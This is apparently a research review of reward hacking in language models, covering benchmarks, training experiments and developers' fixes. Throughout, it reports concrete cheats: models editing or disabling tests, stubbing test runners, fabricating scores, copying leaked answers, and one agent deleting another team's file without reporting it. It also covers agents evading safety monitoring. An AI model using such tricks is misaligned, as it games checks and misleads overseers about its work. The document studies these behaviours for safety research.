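Zhong and colleagues also found that models often cheated even when they couldn't edit anything. In the simpler LiveCodeBench set-up, a model had no tools. It saw the tests in its prompt, submitted a function and received feedback on failures. When the prompt asked only for a function that followed the specification and told the model not to modify the tests, GPT-5 and o3 cheated on more than 85% of the tasks with contradictory tests. Some of this may have been confusion, since a programmer might reasonably treat a test as part of the requirements.

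The strictest prompt reduced these rates to 1% for GPT-5 and 33% for o3. This effect is much larger than the one METR found when it told models not to cheat, perhaps because this prompt also gave the model the option to stop and explain what was wrong with the test.

Tools seemed to make cheating more common overall. On the SWE-bench tasks, a fuller set of tools increased both honest success and cheating. Most models also cheated more with tools on LiveCodeBench, but o3 did not.

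### When an honest solution exists

Models cannot pass the tasks in *ImpossibleBench* honestly. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested 13 models on tasks they could solve honestly with a shell, Python and a file system. The tasks involved building data pipelines, searching logs, speeding up programs and reconstructing damaged datasets.

In one log-searching task, an honest solution took about eight tool calls. OpenAI's o3 listed the folder, found a file of precomputed answers that the instructions hadn't mentioned, and copied them in two calls. In another task, R1-Zero was supposed to train and evaluate a model. It read the script that checked submissions and found that it never loaded the trained model. R1-Zero then made up plausible scores and saved an empty model file, and the submission passed the visible checks.

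Across the benchmark, R1-Zero exploited the environment in 13.9% of cases and DeepSeek-V3 in 0.6%. The two share an architecture and pretraining, so the gap must come from what DeepSeek did afterwards. But they differ in more than reinforcement learning. V3's post-training was mainly supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples of how an assistant should answer, and R1-Zero had no such stage. R1-Zero also reasons at length before it acts, which could give it more opportunity to notice a shortcut. Thaman therefore treats the comparison as evidence about whole training pipelines rather than about reinforcement learning alone.

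The smallest percentages are also doubtful. Thaman ran 10 instances of each type of task, with six scored steps in each, so even one exploit should amount to more than 1%. But V3's rates for the four types range from 0.4% to 0.8%, so they can't be simple proportions. This problem can't explain a gap of 13 percentage points, but it does mean that differences among the models with very low rates mean little.

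Thaman then added four defences, first one at a time and then together:

| Environment | Exploit rate across all models |
|---|---|
| Original | 6.5% |
| Randomised file names or codes | 5.2% |
| Verification of each step | 4.4% |
| Removal of unneeded files and folders | 4.1% |
| Separate grader with strict parsing and protected files | 3.8% |
| All four | 0.8% |

Honest success barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%, so the models hadn't needed the extra access to do the work. Removing unneeded files prevented only about a third of the exploits. Part of that reduction was automatic, since a model can't copy answers from a deleted folder, and it doesn't show that the models became less inclined to cheat.

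Access doesn't explain the differences between models. In the original environment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and o3 had access to the same files, but their exploit rates were zero and 11.8%. The average rate rose from 4.6% to 9.2% on harder versions of the tasks, which offered the same shortcuts but took more work to solve honestly.

### Searching for answers that aren't there

Gui tested what models do when they can't access the answer. The agents worked on 20 hard tasks from Linux and two other large software projects, in a read-only environment with no internet connection and no later commits. Nearly every model still searched for the fix. Agents typically began with an honest attempt, then looked for later commits, inspected Git's raw storage, and finally searched the rest of the disk.

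Gui argues that models learned this habit in training environments that leaked the answers. That is plausible, but the experiment included only finished models, so it can't show where the habit came from. Some of the behaviour Gui counts may also be innocent, since an engineer fixing a build problem might well list the installed packages or header files.

Attempts were much rarer in *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, where reviewers found them in 38 of 2,912 trials (1.3%). Tampering with the grader never raised a score, because the grader used its own clean copy of the project and the checking code. The two results are hard to compare because Gui selected tasks likely to provoke hacking. Both results show that restricting access can make an attempt useless without preventing it. A useless attempt earns no reward during training, so such attempts should become less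 common.

Results from the coding company Cursor also suggest that models differ in how they use the same access. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain compared scores on SWE-bench Pro, a set of software repair tasks, before and after Cursor removed the project history and most internet access. Claude Opus 4.8, at its highest setting, fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than one point. It had the same opportunity to look up the fixes, but evidently either didn't do so or didn't need to.

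An AI auditor judged that Opus 4.8 had retrieved the published fix in 63% of its successful runs, which would be about 55% of all the tasks. The model's score fell by only 14 points when it could no longer retrieve fixes, so it could apparently have solved most of those tasks itself, but access had made copying easier.

### Cheating with text alone

Logic puzzles provide the clearest evidence that hacking doesn't require file access. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff and colleagues described a set of trains to a model and told it which ones were heading east. The model had to state a general rule, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car", but a simple checker tested only whether the rule labeled each train in the puzzle correctly.

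Some models listed the eastbound trains by name instead of giving a rule. Others wrote the list in the form of a rule that mentioned particular cars. To detect both, the team renamed the trains and cars and tested the same answer again, since only a real rule still works after the names change.

In 1,000 puzzles, GPT-5 nano used 368 of these shortcuts and GPT-5 used 4. The paper describes the behaviour as specific to models trained with RLVR, though OpenAI hasn't confirmed how it trained the GPT models. The models the paper classes as trained without RLVR used none. But two OLMo 3 models trained with RLVR also used none, so RLVR doesn't always lead to this shortcut, even with a checker that would accept it.

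Helff and colleagues provide stronger evidence from a training experiment. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model for about 500 steps, changing only the checker. With the simple checker, the model's reward and its score on the renamed puzzles rose together until about step 250. The reward then kept rising while the renamed-puzzle score levelled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points out of 10. When the reward came from the renamed puzzles, almost no gap appeared. There was only one run of each kind, but the difference was large, and neither model needed file access.

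Someone who asked for a rule and got a list of trains would see at once that the model hadn't done the task. So blatant hacks don't require file access either, though the disguised lists are harder to spot.

Access does affect the evidence that hacking leaves. An edited test leaves a clear record in the project's files, but a reviewer may have to find it in a long transcript. When Zhong and colleagues used language models as monitors to identify cheating, the monitors caught 86% to 89% of cases on the LiveCodeBench problems but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench. In one case the monitors missed, the task was to stop using outdated option names, but the agent gave those names priority to satisfy the altered test and described this as backward compatibility. The agents had tools and editable tests on both sets of tasks, so the lower detection rate on SWE-bench probably reflects the size and complexity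 of its projects.

Nobody seems to have measured how much access to files and tools contributed to hacking during training, because the studies that varied this access mostly tested finished models. A direct experiment would train copies of one model on the same tasks, with the tests editable for some copies and inaccessible to others. If access matters mainly because it offers hacks that work on any task, hacking should spread more slowly in the restricted copies and depend more on the details of each task.

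## Did the hacks come from the pretrained model or from tasks too hard to solve?

Models with access to the same files and tests can cheat at very different rates, so opportunity alone doesn't explain hacking. One explanation is that models already knew how to cheat, and reinforcement learning only made them do it more. Another is that they cheat on tasks where honest attempts almost never earn a reward. Experiments support both explanations, which are compatible because earlier training affects how often a model tries a hack, and task difficulty affects how often honest attempts are rewarded instead.

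### What it means to inherit a hack

In a weak sense, every hack a model learns comes from the pretrained model, because reinforcement learning can only reinforce responses the model already produces. The same is true of correct solutions, so this explains very little about why models learn to hack.

A stronger claim is that training preserves the original ratio of hacks to correct solutions among the accepted responses to each prompt, as the optimum under a KL penalty does. If the share of hacks among accepted responses to the same prompt rises, training has amplified hacking.

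A model can also learn to cheat between pretraining and reinforcement learning. At this stage, developers often fine-tune it on example responses, which another model may have written.

### A faulty test suite with little effect

The best evidence for the stronger claim is Zhang (2026), *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*. Zhang preregistered the main comparison, fixing the analysis before collecting the data. The tasks came from MBPP, a set of short Python problems with about three tests each, and its extension MBPP+, which adds about 105 tests per problem. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on 250 of the problems, using the original tests as the reward in five runs and the extra tests in another five. Each run lasted 400 steps, with no KL penalty.

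The original tests accepted many programs that the extra tests rejected. On problems where this had already happened with programs the model wrote before training, 45.9% of rewarded responses failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on the rest. Yet training on the original tests produced models almost as capable as training on the extra tests. On 292 new problems, the models trained on the extra tests scored 0.20 percentage points higher. Zhang's upper bound on the gap was 0.75 points, well within the 1.5 points Zhang had set in advance as the largest acceptable loss. But training raised scores by only about 2 points in total, so a gap of 0.75 points would be more than a third of the gain.

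Errors didn't become more common as training on the faulty tests went on, either. The share of rewarded programs that failed the extra tests was 14.5% in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. Zhang repeated the experiment with two other small models and found no growth, even in new runs of 800 steps. However, a rise of four points would probably have gone undetected in the runs with one of them, Llama-3.2-1B.

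Zhang then checked whether the untrained models already made the same mistakes. For 9 of 11 persistent errors, the typical wrong output made up at least as large a share of the untrained models' accepted errors as of the trained models'. Zhang concludes that training selected existing errors and did not teach new ones. This check was exploratory, so it is weaker evidence than the preregistered comparison. The wrong outputs did become more common among all responses, because training made accepted responses of every kind more common.

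We can learn little about blatant hacks from the study, because the wrong programs read like honest attempts. Zhang reviewed all 2,821 accepted errors from the first model and judged about 48% of them to be genuinely wrong. Most of the others had failed for reasons such as mistakes in the extra tests. For the largest persistent error, all 55 genuinely wrong programs were different, and a search for known hacks found none. The programs had little in common that training could have spread to other problems. Li and colleagues would predict that training suppresses errors this narrow, but in Zhang's runs they mostly persisted.

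### Fewer than 200 bad examples

A hack that works on every task can spread from a few examples. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) uses a number game in which a model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The model receives two Python files, one stating the problem and one checking the answer, and it can rewrite both. It can pass by finding a correct expression, by changing the target, or by making the check always return true.

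The team first trained eight models on this game with reinforcement learning alone. Two learned to hack, and the other six got better at the game. The team then fine-tuned models on about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini before running reinforcement learning. They had kept every solution that passed the check, a common way to filter such data, but about 1.2% of these solutions cheated.

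After fine-tuning, the models still almost never hacked. Within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, several learned to exploit the check, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct ended up cheating in 96% of its responses. When the team removed the cheating examples and ran the same reinforcement learning, hacking stayed near zero and the model solved about 78% of the problems.

Neither explanation, in its simple form, fits this comparison. The tasks weren't too hard, since the same model could learn to solve most of them. Reinforcement learning also changed the mix of accepted responses, raising the share that were hacks from almost none to nearly all. The bad examples made the hack available to the model, and reinforcement learning then made it much more common.

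Some models were less easily affected. Llama-3.1-8B saw the same examples and hardly ever hacked, while the hacking rates of Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B stayed below 20%. The proportion of hacks among the examples also mattered. In a separate test with 2,000 examples, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were hacks, all three small models were slowest to start hacking at 5%. One of them, Qwen2.5-3B, levelled off at a hacking rate of about 19% when 5% of the examples were hacks, and at roughly 45% to 52% at the higher proportions.

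The examples may also have influenced which hack a model learned. The fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct almost always disabled the check, while Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which learned to hack through reinforcement learning alone, always changed the target. But these are different models, so the examples may not be the reason.

The hacking carried over to HumanEval, a set of ordinary programming problems. Khalifa and colleagues had another model judge whether the models had cheated in solutions that passed the visible tests. The cheating rate for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, one of the two models that had learned to hack without bad examples, rose from 4% before fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to 41% after both. The effect of reinforcement learning is clearer for Qwen3-8B, whose rate rose from 3% after fine-tuning to 17% after reinforcement learning. On HumanEval the models hard-coded the values in the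 visible tests, so they had learned something broader than how to disable one check.

### Knowing a hack and being inclined to use it

Two models can be equally good at finding hacks but use them at very different rates. *Investigating reward hacking*, from the nonprofit research group EleutherAI, describes an experiment with about 750 coding problems and 26 kinds of exploit. Each kind had its own faulty checker, and the problem descriptions contained clues to the flaw. Under reinforcement learning, Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters learned hacking very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt asked them to look for exploits. Many of the apparent hacks were genuine attempts at a solution, with bugs that the checker had missed.

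EleutherAI then fine-tuned models on 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on the other 13. When told to look for exploits, Qwen3-32B and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B each found about 35%. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS still used exploits in about 25% of cases, but Qwen3 did so in fewer than 5%. EleutherAI suspects that the smaller Qwen3 models learned so slowly because they, too, tend not to generalise to new exploits without being told to look for them.

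Qwen3-4B quickly learned to overwrite a test function in the experiments by Wong, Engels and Nanda, so Qwen3 models aren't resistant to hacking in general. That one trick worked on every problem in those experiments, while EleutherAI's problems called for many different exploits, and learning one probably did little to help with the others.

Other teams have tried to teach models about hacks without showing them any examples of cheating. Golechha, Black and Bloom, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, trained four models on about 70,000 synthetic documents, such as news articles and blog posts, that described three ways to fool a test suite. The models learned the facts but mostly became no more likely to hack. During reinforcement learning with no mention of the hacks in the prompt, both Olmo 3 models learned to hack in both of their runs, but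 neither GPT-OSS model did. When the prompt also described the hacks, all four models learned them.

GPT-OSS was quicker than Qwen3 to generalise hacking in one study and slower than Olmo 3 to learn it in another. The studies used different tasks and training methods, so they don't support a ranking of model families by how prone they are to cheat.

*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* compares the same two ways of supplying knowledge of the hacks on four other models, using very hard programming problems. In some runs, the system prompt described the three hacks. In others, the prompt didn't mention them, but the model had trained on about 47,000 documents about them. All four models learned to hack in both settings.

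When the prompt described the hacks, nearly every accepted solution was a hack, usually an early exit. When the models learned about the hacks from documents instead, Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B mostly used early exits, while Qwen2.5-Coder-14B mostly patched the test report. These models received the same amount of training, so that can't explain the difference. The documents described the hacks as misaligned, and some prompts forbade them, but the prohibitions only delayed the hacking and modestly reduced it. The two settings also differed in other ways, so the results don't show which source of knowledge has the stronger effect.

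In the control runs, models given only reinforcement learning or only the documents rarely passed even the faulty checker. The problems were too hard to solve honestly, and models that hadn't read about the hacks rarely found another way to pass. So hard tasks alone were not enough to produce hacking in these runs.

More capable models may learn to hack without the documents. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained GPT-OSS-120B and Kimi K2.5 on a varied set of exploitable coding tasks, with no documents or hints about the hacks. Both learned to hack. GPT-OSS replaced the program that ran the tests with a dummy that always reported success, which worked even on tasks designed to have no universal hack. Kimi hacked less often at the start and was harder to train, although Yudelson and Ivanov also had trouble finding good training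 settings for it. Both models had presumably read a lot about testing tools during pretraining.

Even a small increase in how often a model tries a hack could bring the first attempt much earlier in training. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained an Anthropic model on documents that described Claude as prone to reward hacking but contained no demonstrations. Its attempts to overwrite a test function rose from 0.02% to 0.09% of responses. At that higher rate, the first attempt would come after about 1,100 rollouts on average, instead of about 5,000. Qwen3-4B had the same 0.09% rate before it learned to overwrite its tests, though Deng and colleagues found that a higher starting rate doesn't always bring earlier hacking. When Hu and colleagues added more realistic post-training, the attempts fell back to about zero, so the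 effect might disappear before a developer began training on coding tasks.

### Tasks with no honest way to pass

A task with no honest solution can teach a model to cheat, or it can teach nothing if no rollout finds a hack.

Such tasks are easy to create by accident. In *Simulated Users & Sad AIs*, the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn cites two carefully made benchmarks. Epoch AI found errors in about a third of the official solutions to FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems that experts had reviewed. OpenAI audited part of SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, and found that 18.8% of the audited tasks had tests for behaviour the description never mentioned. A model trained on tasks like these could sometimes pass only by getting around the grader or finding out what it checked. These figures show that mistakes easily get past careful reviewers, but neither benchmark was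 meant for training, so the figures don't measure how common such mistakes are in developers' training data.

1a3orn also argues that training may seldom reward a model for giving up. Many tasks have no simulated user the model could tell that it is stuck, so it gets no reward for stopping. Developers can add tasks where reporting a problem is the right answer, such as a request to edit a file that doesn't exist. But if all of those tasks are short, the model may learn that giving up after a long effort is never rewarded. 1a3orn has no direct evidence about the tasks that companies use and calls these ideas speculative. The ideas do fit one result from Zhong and colleagues, whose strictest prompt let models stop and report a faulty test, and greatly reduced cheating.

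Honest attempts at a task can also earn very little reward even when the task is graded correctly. According to 1a3orn, models learn most from tasks at the edge of their ability, which they usually fail on one attempt but can pass within 64. If a model solves a task once in 64 attempts on average, a group of 16 rollouts contains no correct solution about 78% of the time. When a rollout in one of those groups hacks the checker, no correct solution is rewarded alongside it. So if their checkers have gaps, the tasks that most improve a model are also unusually likely to teach it to hack.

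Researchers use this to study hacking. *Shallow Beliefs* trains on 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests. Golechha and colleagues got more consistent hacking after switching to harder problems, chosen so that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved only about 5% of them. But they made other changes at the same time, so this isn't a controlled test of difficulty.

Hard tasks might encourage hacking even when the checker never rewards a hack. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, which 1a3orn cites, collected solutions from a model that was told it could write special cases for incorrect tests. It then removed every solution that did so and trained a model on the rest without that instruction. The trained model still hacked far more often than it had before training. 1a3orn suggests that reinforcement learning on hard tasks could likewise reinforce reasoning that leans toward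 cheating, even in rollouts that end in an honest solution.

### Experiments that vary difficulty

The most direct evidence about difficulty during training is still the drop in hacking that Wong and colleagues saw when they added easier problems.

In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) examined more closely how often honest attempts have to succeed. In one of their tasks, a model judges whether a program is correct. It can answer "buggy" and give an input on which the program fails, which a checker can confirm. Or it can answer "correct", which is rewarded without a check, so bluffing "correct" on a buggy program always gets the reward.

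Let b be the payment for the bluff, r the payment for a valid counterexample, and p the chance that the model's counterexample works. An honest attempt earns pr on average, so honesty should survive if

pr/b > 1

With b = 1 and p = 0.7, a reward of 1.2 for a valid counterexample gives a ratio of 0.84, which favours bluffing, while a reward of 1.6 gives 1.12, which favours honesty. No run with a ratio above 1 ended in collapse, meaning honest answers on at most 20% of the items where a bluff was possible.

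They also changed the success rate directly in logic puzzles with the same structure as the programming task. Rewarding only valid proofs during training raised one model's success rate from 66% to 77%. They then trained the original and improved models with the same reward scheme for bluffs and honest answers. None of the three runs from the original model stayed honest, but all three from the improved model did.

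A further control shows that improvement during training matters too. Bottman and Oblomkov compared the real checker with a lottery that rewarded honest answers at random, at the model's initial success rate. Both gave the same average reward at the start, but the lottery gave the model nothing extra for getting better. At a ratio of 0.95, slightly below the threshold, all four runs with the real checker first moved toward bluffing and then recovered, ending between 68% and 85% honest. All four lottery runs collapsed. The race in the paper's title is whether honest attempts become good enough before bluffs replace them.

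Raising the reward for the honest answer isn't a complete solution. At a reward ratio of 3, two code models called about half of all correct programs buggy, because training on the buggy programs had also changed their answers on the correct ones.

In ordinary pass-or-fail training, a hack and a correct solution both earn 1, so the ratio is p. Since p is below 1 unless honest attempts always succeed, a hack that always works should have the advantage. But a blatant hack may appear in one in a thousand attempts or fewer, whereas Bottman and Oblomkov's models could bluff from the start by giving one of two standard answers. Honest success can therefore improve a great deal before a blatant hack has much influence on the updates. This probably explains why easier problems protected some of Wong and colleagues' runs but not all.

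Models that have finished training also cheat more on harder tasks. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five models on Wordle, the Tower of Hanoi and a sliding-tile puzzle, each with five levels of difficulty and deliberately planted hacks. For most models and games, the hacking rate rose steadily with difficulty. The study ran only ten games for each combination. Because it involved no training, it shows how difficulty affects an existing tendency to hack but can't explain where that tendency came from.

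### How the explanations fit together

A model's prior knowledge and the difficulty of its tasks don't depend on how long training lasts. Changing either can change the outcome of runs of the same length, as removing the bad examples did in *Countdown-Code*. But pretraining can't account for every difference between models. R1-Zero cheated far more often than DeepSeek-V3 on Thaman's tasks, although both came from the same pretrained model.

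On any one task, the balance depends on how often the model tries a hack that works compared with how often it succeeds honestly. On the hard prompt in the earlier example, hacks were ten times as common as correct answers, so cutting the hacking rate tenfold or raising the honest success rate tenfold would have made the two equally common.

Accepted errors don't always spread during training, even when correct solutions are rare. Zhang looked at tasks where every accepted program from the untrained model had failed the extra tests. On these tasks, only 14.9% of the groups with both rewarded and unrewarded responses contained a correct solution, compared with 98.8% on tasks with no known errors. Although the accepted errors had few correct solutions to compete with, their share didn't grow during training. Zhang's wrong programs lacked a trick that would also work on other problems.

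Models can also learn to cheat from an earlier model that did so when problems were too hard for it. Khalifa and colleagues noticed that o4-mini sometimes cheated when it couldn't find a correct solution, and they used those solutions as the bad examples in their fine-tuning data. Cheating could spread the same way whenever developers train a new model on an older model's solutions that passed the tests. Inheritance may therefore explain more of the hacking in later models than in the first ones that cheated openly.

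## What happened to hacking when developers changed their training?

Several models released in late 2026 cheat much less in tests than older ones, after their developers repaired training environments and changed what they rewarded. Developers seem to have kept increasing the amount of reinforcement learning over the same period, so that amount alone can't determine how often models hack. But the developers changed several things at once, and the tests may miss some of the remaining cheating.

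### How often the newest models cheat

Nobody seems to have run the same test on the leading developers' models from early 2025 to late 2026. The reward hacking rates METR reported for 2025 ranged from 1–2% on two broad sets of tasks to nearly 100% on one task, and the rates for 2026 vary almost as much.

In *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (TechRadar, December 6), Cawley (2026) reported that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. The figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests run by the AI security company Gray Swan. The tracker's reward hacking benchmark covers 20 models and gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios.

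According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), the scenarios take place in 11 environments, and Gray Swan ran each variant five times. An agent counts as cheating if it tampers with the scorer, reaches a goal in a way that undermines it, or crosses a boundary it should not. In one case, an agent had to free up space in a build cache, a store of compiled files that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

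The rates below come from the tracker, except those for the two Claude models, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash, which come from *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) on the Ukrainian site InternetUA.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
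| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

These figures mostly compare rival developers at one time. They show that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models cheat less than their competitors', but not whether they cheat less than those developers' earlier models. Google's three models do suggest a decline from one generation to the next, but its Flash models are smaller and faster, so size could explain part of the decline. The gap between the top two models may reflect only a handful of runs.

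Earlier in the year, OpenAI's models showed no clear decline in cheating. In July 2026, UK AISI published results for five models on cybersecurity tasks that require a model to find a secret string hidden in a simulated system. All five cheated (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese news report, gives the counts. GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 67 of 475 runs (14.1%), GPT-5.5 in 54 (11.4%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 60 (12.6%). Differences of that size could easily be due to chance. Claude Opus 4.7 tried in 9.1% of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. The attempts included searching the internet for published solutions, attacking systems outside the task, and probing the evaluation software for leaked answers.

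If OpenAI's models did become more honest, most of the change probably came after GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's own comparison suggests this. Its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra describes a simulation based on more than 54,000 tasks that OpenAI staff had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. Astra received about half as many flags as GPT-5.6 Sol for the more severe kinds of misaligned behaviour, but those flags cover more than reward hacking.

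Anthropic's figures also fall, though not steadily. One set comes from coding tasks that a model can't complete honestly. A web summary of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, *Reward Hacking*, gives these rates:

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Prompt that discourages hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% |

All four rates are multiples of 2.5%, so each cell may have had as few as 40 attempts. If so, the difference between the models on the ordinary prompt could well be noise.

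Anthropic found a larger drop when it assessed four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations. It recreated one incident as a simulated task that could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope. Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic calls Mythos 5 an outlier on the behaviours involved, so part of the improvement may be due to comparing the newer models with an unusually bad one.

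The choice of test can change both the measured rates of hacking and the ranking of models. Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 are tied on Gray Swan's benchmark. But when the pseudonymous researcher peralice ran both on an unfinished benchmark of tasks with tempting shortcuts, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30% (*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, 2026). Nearly all of Fable's cheating came from two environments.

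### What the developers say they changed

The most detailed published account is Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), posted on August 31. It reports that defective training environments contribute disproportionately to misaligned behaviour. The defects it names are environments where a model can cheat and environments that a model can't solve without cheating.

Anthropic noticed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's tendency to hack only late in that model's training, and has been building tools to spot unwanted behaviour during training since then. In February 2026, it discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Claude Mythos Preview. The model had started writing notes to "the reviewer" in code comments, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and was exploiting a reward meant to encourage honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. Anthropic restarted from a checkpoint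 saved before the model had learned these habits and changed the environments to keep it from learning them again.

By spring, automated tools were reviewing every environment before and during training, but a person had to judge each one the tools flagged. Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could check them, and reward hacks and misconfigurations "started outpacing our ability to filter or fix them". In April, it froze all changes to its production environments for about a month. It rebuilt the software that runs them, wrote a specification that every reward and environment has to meet, and required repaired environments to pass a new review before returning to training.

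During the freeze, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments in its production mix. That figure includes broken tasks and misconfigurations as well as opportunities to hack, so the share a model could exploit was smaller, but Anthropic doesn't say by how much. Some flawed environments still got through afterwards and stayed in training too long because human reviewers had dismissed the flags on them as false alarms.

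Anthropic also changed its rewards, adding what it calls alignment training environments, which it reports can substantially reduce reward hacking. In its later assessment of the cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic tested for a related fault, biased reasoning, in which a model reads evidence selectively to justify what it is doing. Adding more alignment environments to reinforcement learning reduced this fault on an evaluation not used in training.

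OpenAI describes its changes much less specifically. For GPT-6 Astra, it mentions improvements "spanning the composition of our pre-training data to our grading during reinforcement learning", but doesn't say how much each contributed. Changing the pretraining data would affect which hacks a model tries, and changing the grading would affect which of those hacks earn a reward.

Google's October 2026 account of a new model, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, mentions a training penalty for taking shortcuts, but the best-documented result comes from a run in which that penalty went wrong.

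The effects of instructions are easier to study because a tester can change the prompt without retraining the model. The instruction against hacking lowered Mythos Preview's hacking rate on impossible tasks by 17.5 percentage points and Opus 4.6's by 7.5. METR's plain requests in 2025 had barely changed the rate, so newer models may follow such instructions better. That conclusion is tentative because the samples were small and the tasks differed. These results also come from finished models, and an instruction given during training could have a different effect.

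### Can the amount of training explain the rates?

If hacking rose simply because developers did more reinforcement learning, it should have kept rising as they did still more. Lower hacking rates would rule out this explanation if the models that hacked less were trained with more reinforcement learning, but there is little public evidence that they were.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a joint study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, states without giving figures that every frontier laboratory is scaling up reinforcement learning. Anthropic reports that by spring 2026 it was producing environments faster than ever, but a developer can add environments without adding training steps. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published the number of rollouts or updates for its newest models. The amount of reinforcement learning has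 very likely grown overall, but nobody outside the companies can confirm that GPT-6.2 Astra received more than GPT-5.6 Sol, or quantify the difference.

Even if training did grow for every model, more training could still increase hacking while another change reduced it by more. Suppose that hacks can earn a reward in 10% of a developer's environments. The developer then doubles the amount of training and repairs enough environments to bring that share down to 2%. Rollouts in exploitable environments fall by 60%, although each unrepaired environment gets twice as many as before. The hacking rate would probably fall, even though longer runs would still help a model find the remaining exploits.

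Anthropic tested the effect of exploitable environments more directly. It trained an Opus-class model on 80 real environments that models had hacked in at least one production run or that reviewers had found hackable. In simulations, the trained model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward function and repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring to cheat on a task. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's released models behaved as badly.

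The hacking model differed from the earlier version in both the kind and the amount of training, so comparing the two can't separate those effects. A better control would have been an equally long run on repaired versions of the same 80 environments. The released models provide a partial control, because they also went through extensive reinforcement learning, on a mix that Anthropic had tried to clean. Together with the effect of the alignment environments, this is fairly good evidence that the content of reinforcement learning matters a great deal, and that more training can reduce misbehaviour when it rewards the right things.

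UK AISI reached a similar view from its cybersecurity tests. It thinks cheating depends heavily on the specific techniques used to train a model, including alignment training, and not only on the model's capability.

It is harder to say which of the changes worked. Anthropic hypothesizes that updated reinforcement learning and alignment environments caused the decline in biased reasoning. It found no single root cause for the biased reasoning, which did not become more common over the course of individual training runs. Comparing released Claude models can't isolate the effect of any one change, because between models the company changed its environments, review process and monitoring, and the models also became more capable.

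### A growing sensitivity to the grader

Højmark and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that more training still has a worrying effect. They studied what they call reward-seeking, in which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. A reward-seeking model may not hack, because it will do honest work if it believes the grader rewards honest work.

Højmark and colleagues changed a model's beliefs and measured the effect on its behaviour. Their simplest experiment used two ways of building a list in Python: a compact expression called a list comprehension, and an ordinary loop. They wrote synthetic documents stating that graders reward comprehensions while another authority prefers loops, and fine-tuned one copy of the model on them. They fine-tuned a second copy on documents stating the reverse, then gave both copies the same coding tasks.

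The team measures the grader gap, which is the rate of comprehensions in the first copy's code minus the rate in the second's. If the first copy used comprehensions 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap would be 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. Documents about comprehensions might make any model write more of them, so both copies read about both styles, and the only difference is which style is paired with the grader and which with the other authority.

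The team applied the method to checkpoints from a run that trained OpenAI's o3 for capability, before any safety training. The grader gap tended to rise from early to late checkpoints, whether the other authority was the user, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU regulation. When the documents set two of these authorities against each other instead, the gap between them stayed near zero. So training had made the model more responsive to graders in particular, not to authority in general.

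The same pattern appeared in a test of honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a restricted tool, and then needed the tool to finish the task. One version of the documents had described graders as rewarding honesty, and another as rewarding task completion at any cost. Which version the model had seen affected the late checkpoint's honesty far more than the early one's.

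To check the method, the team measured two open models that the nonprofit Redwood Research had trained to hack. Hacking training raised GPT-OSS-120B's average gap from 33 points to 86. The gap changed far less for Kimi K2.5, which Redwood thought had learned the hacking less thoroughly. The method therefore seems to detect something that hacking training strengthens.

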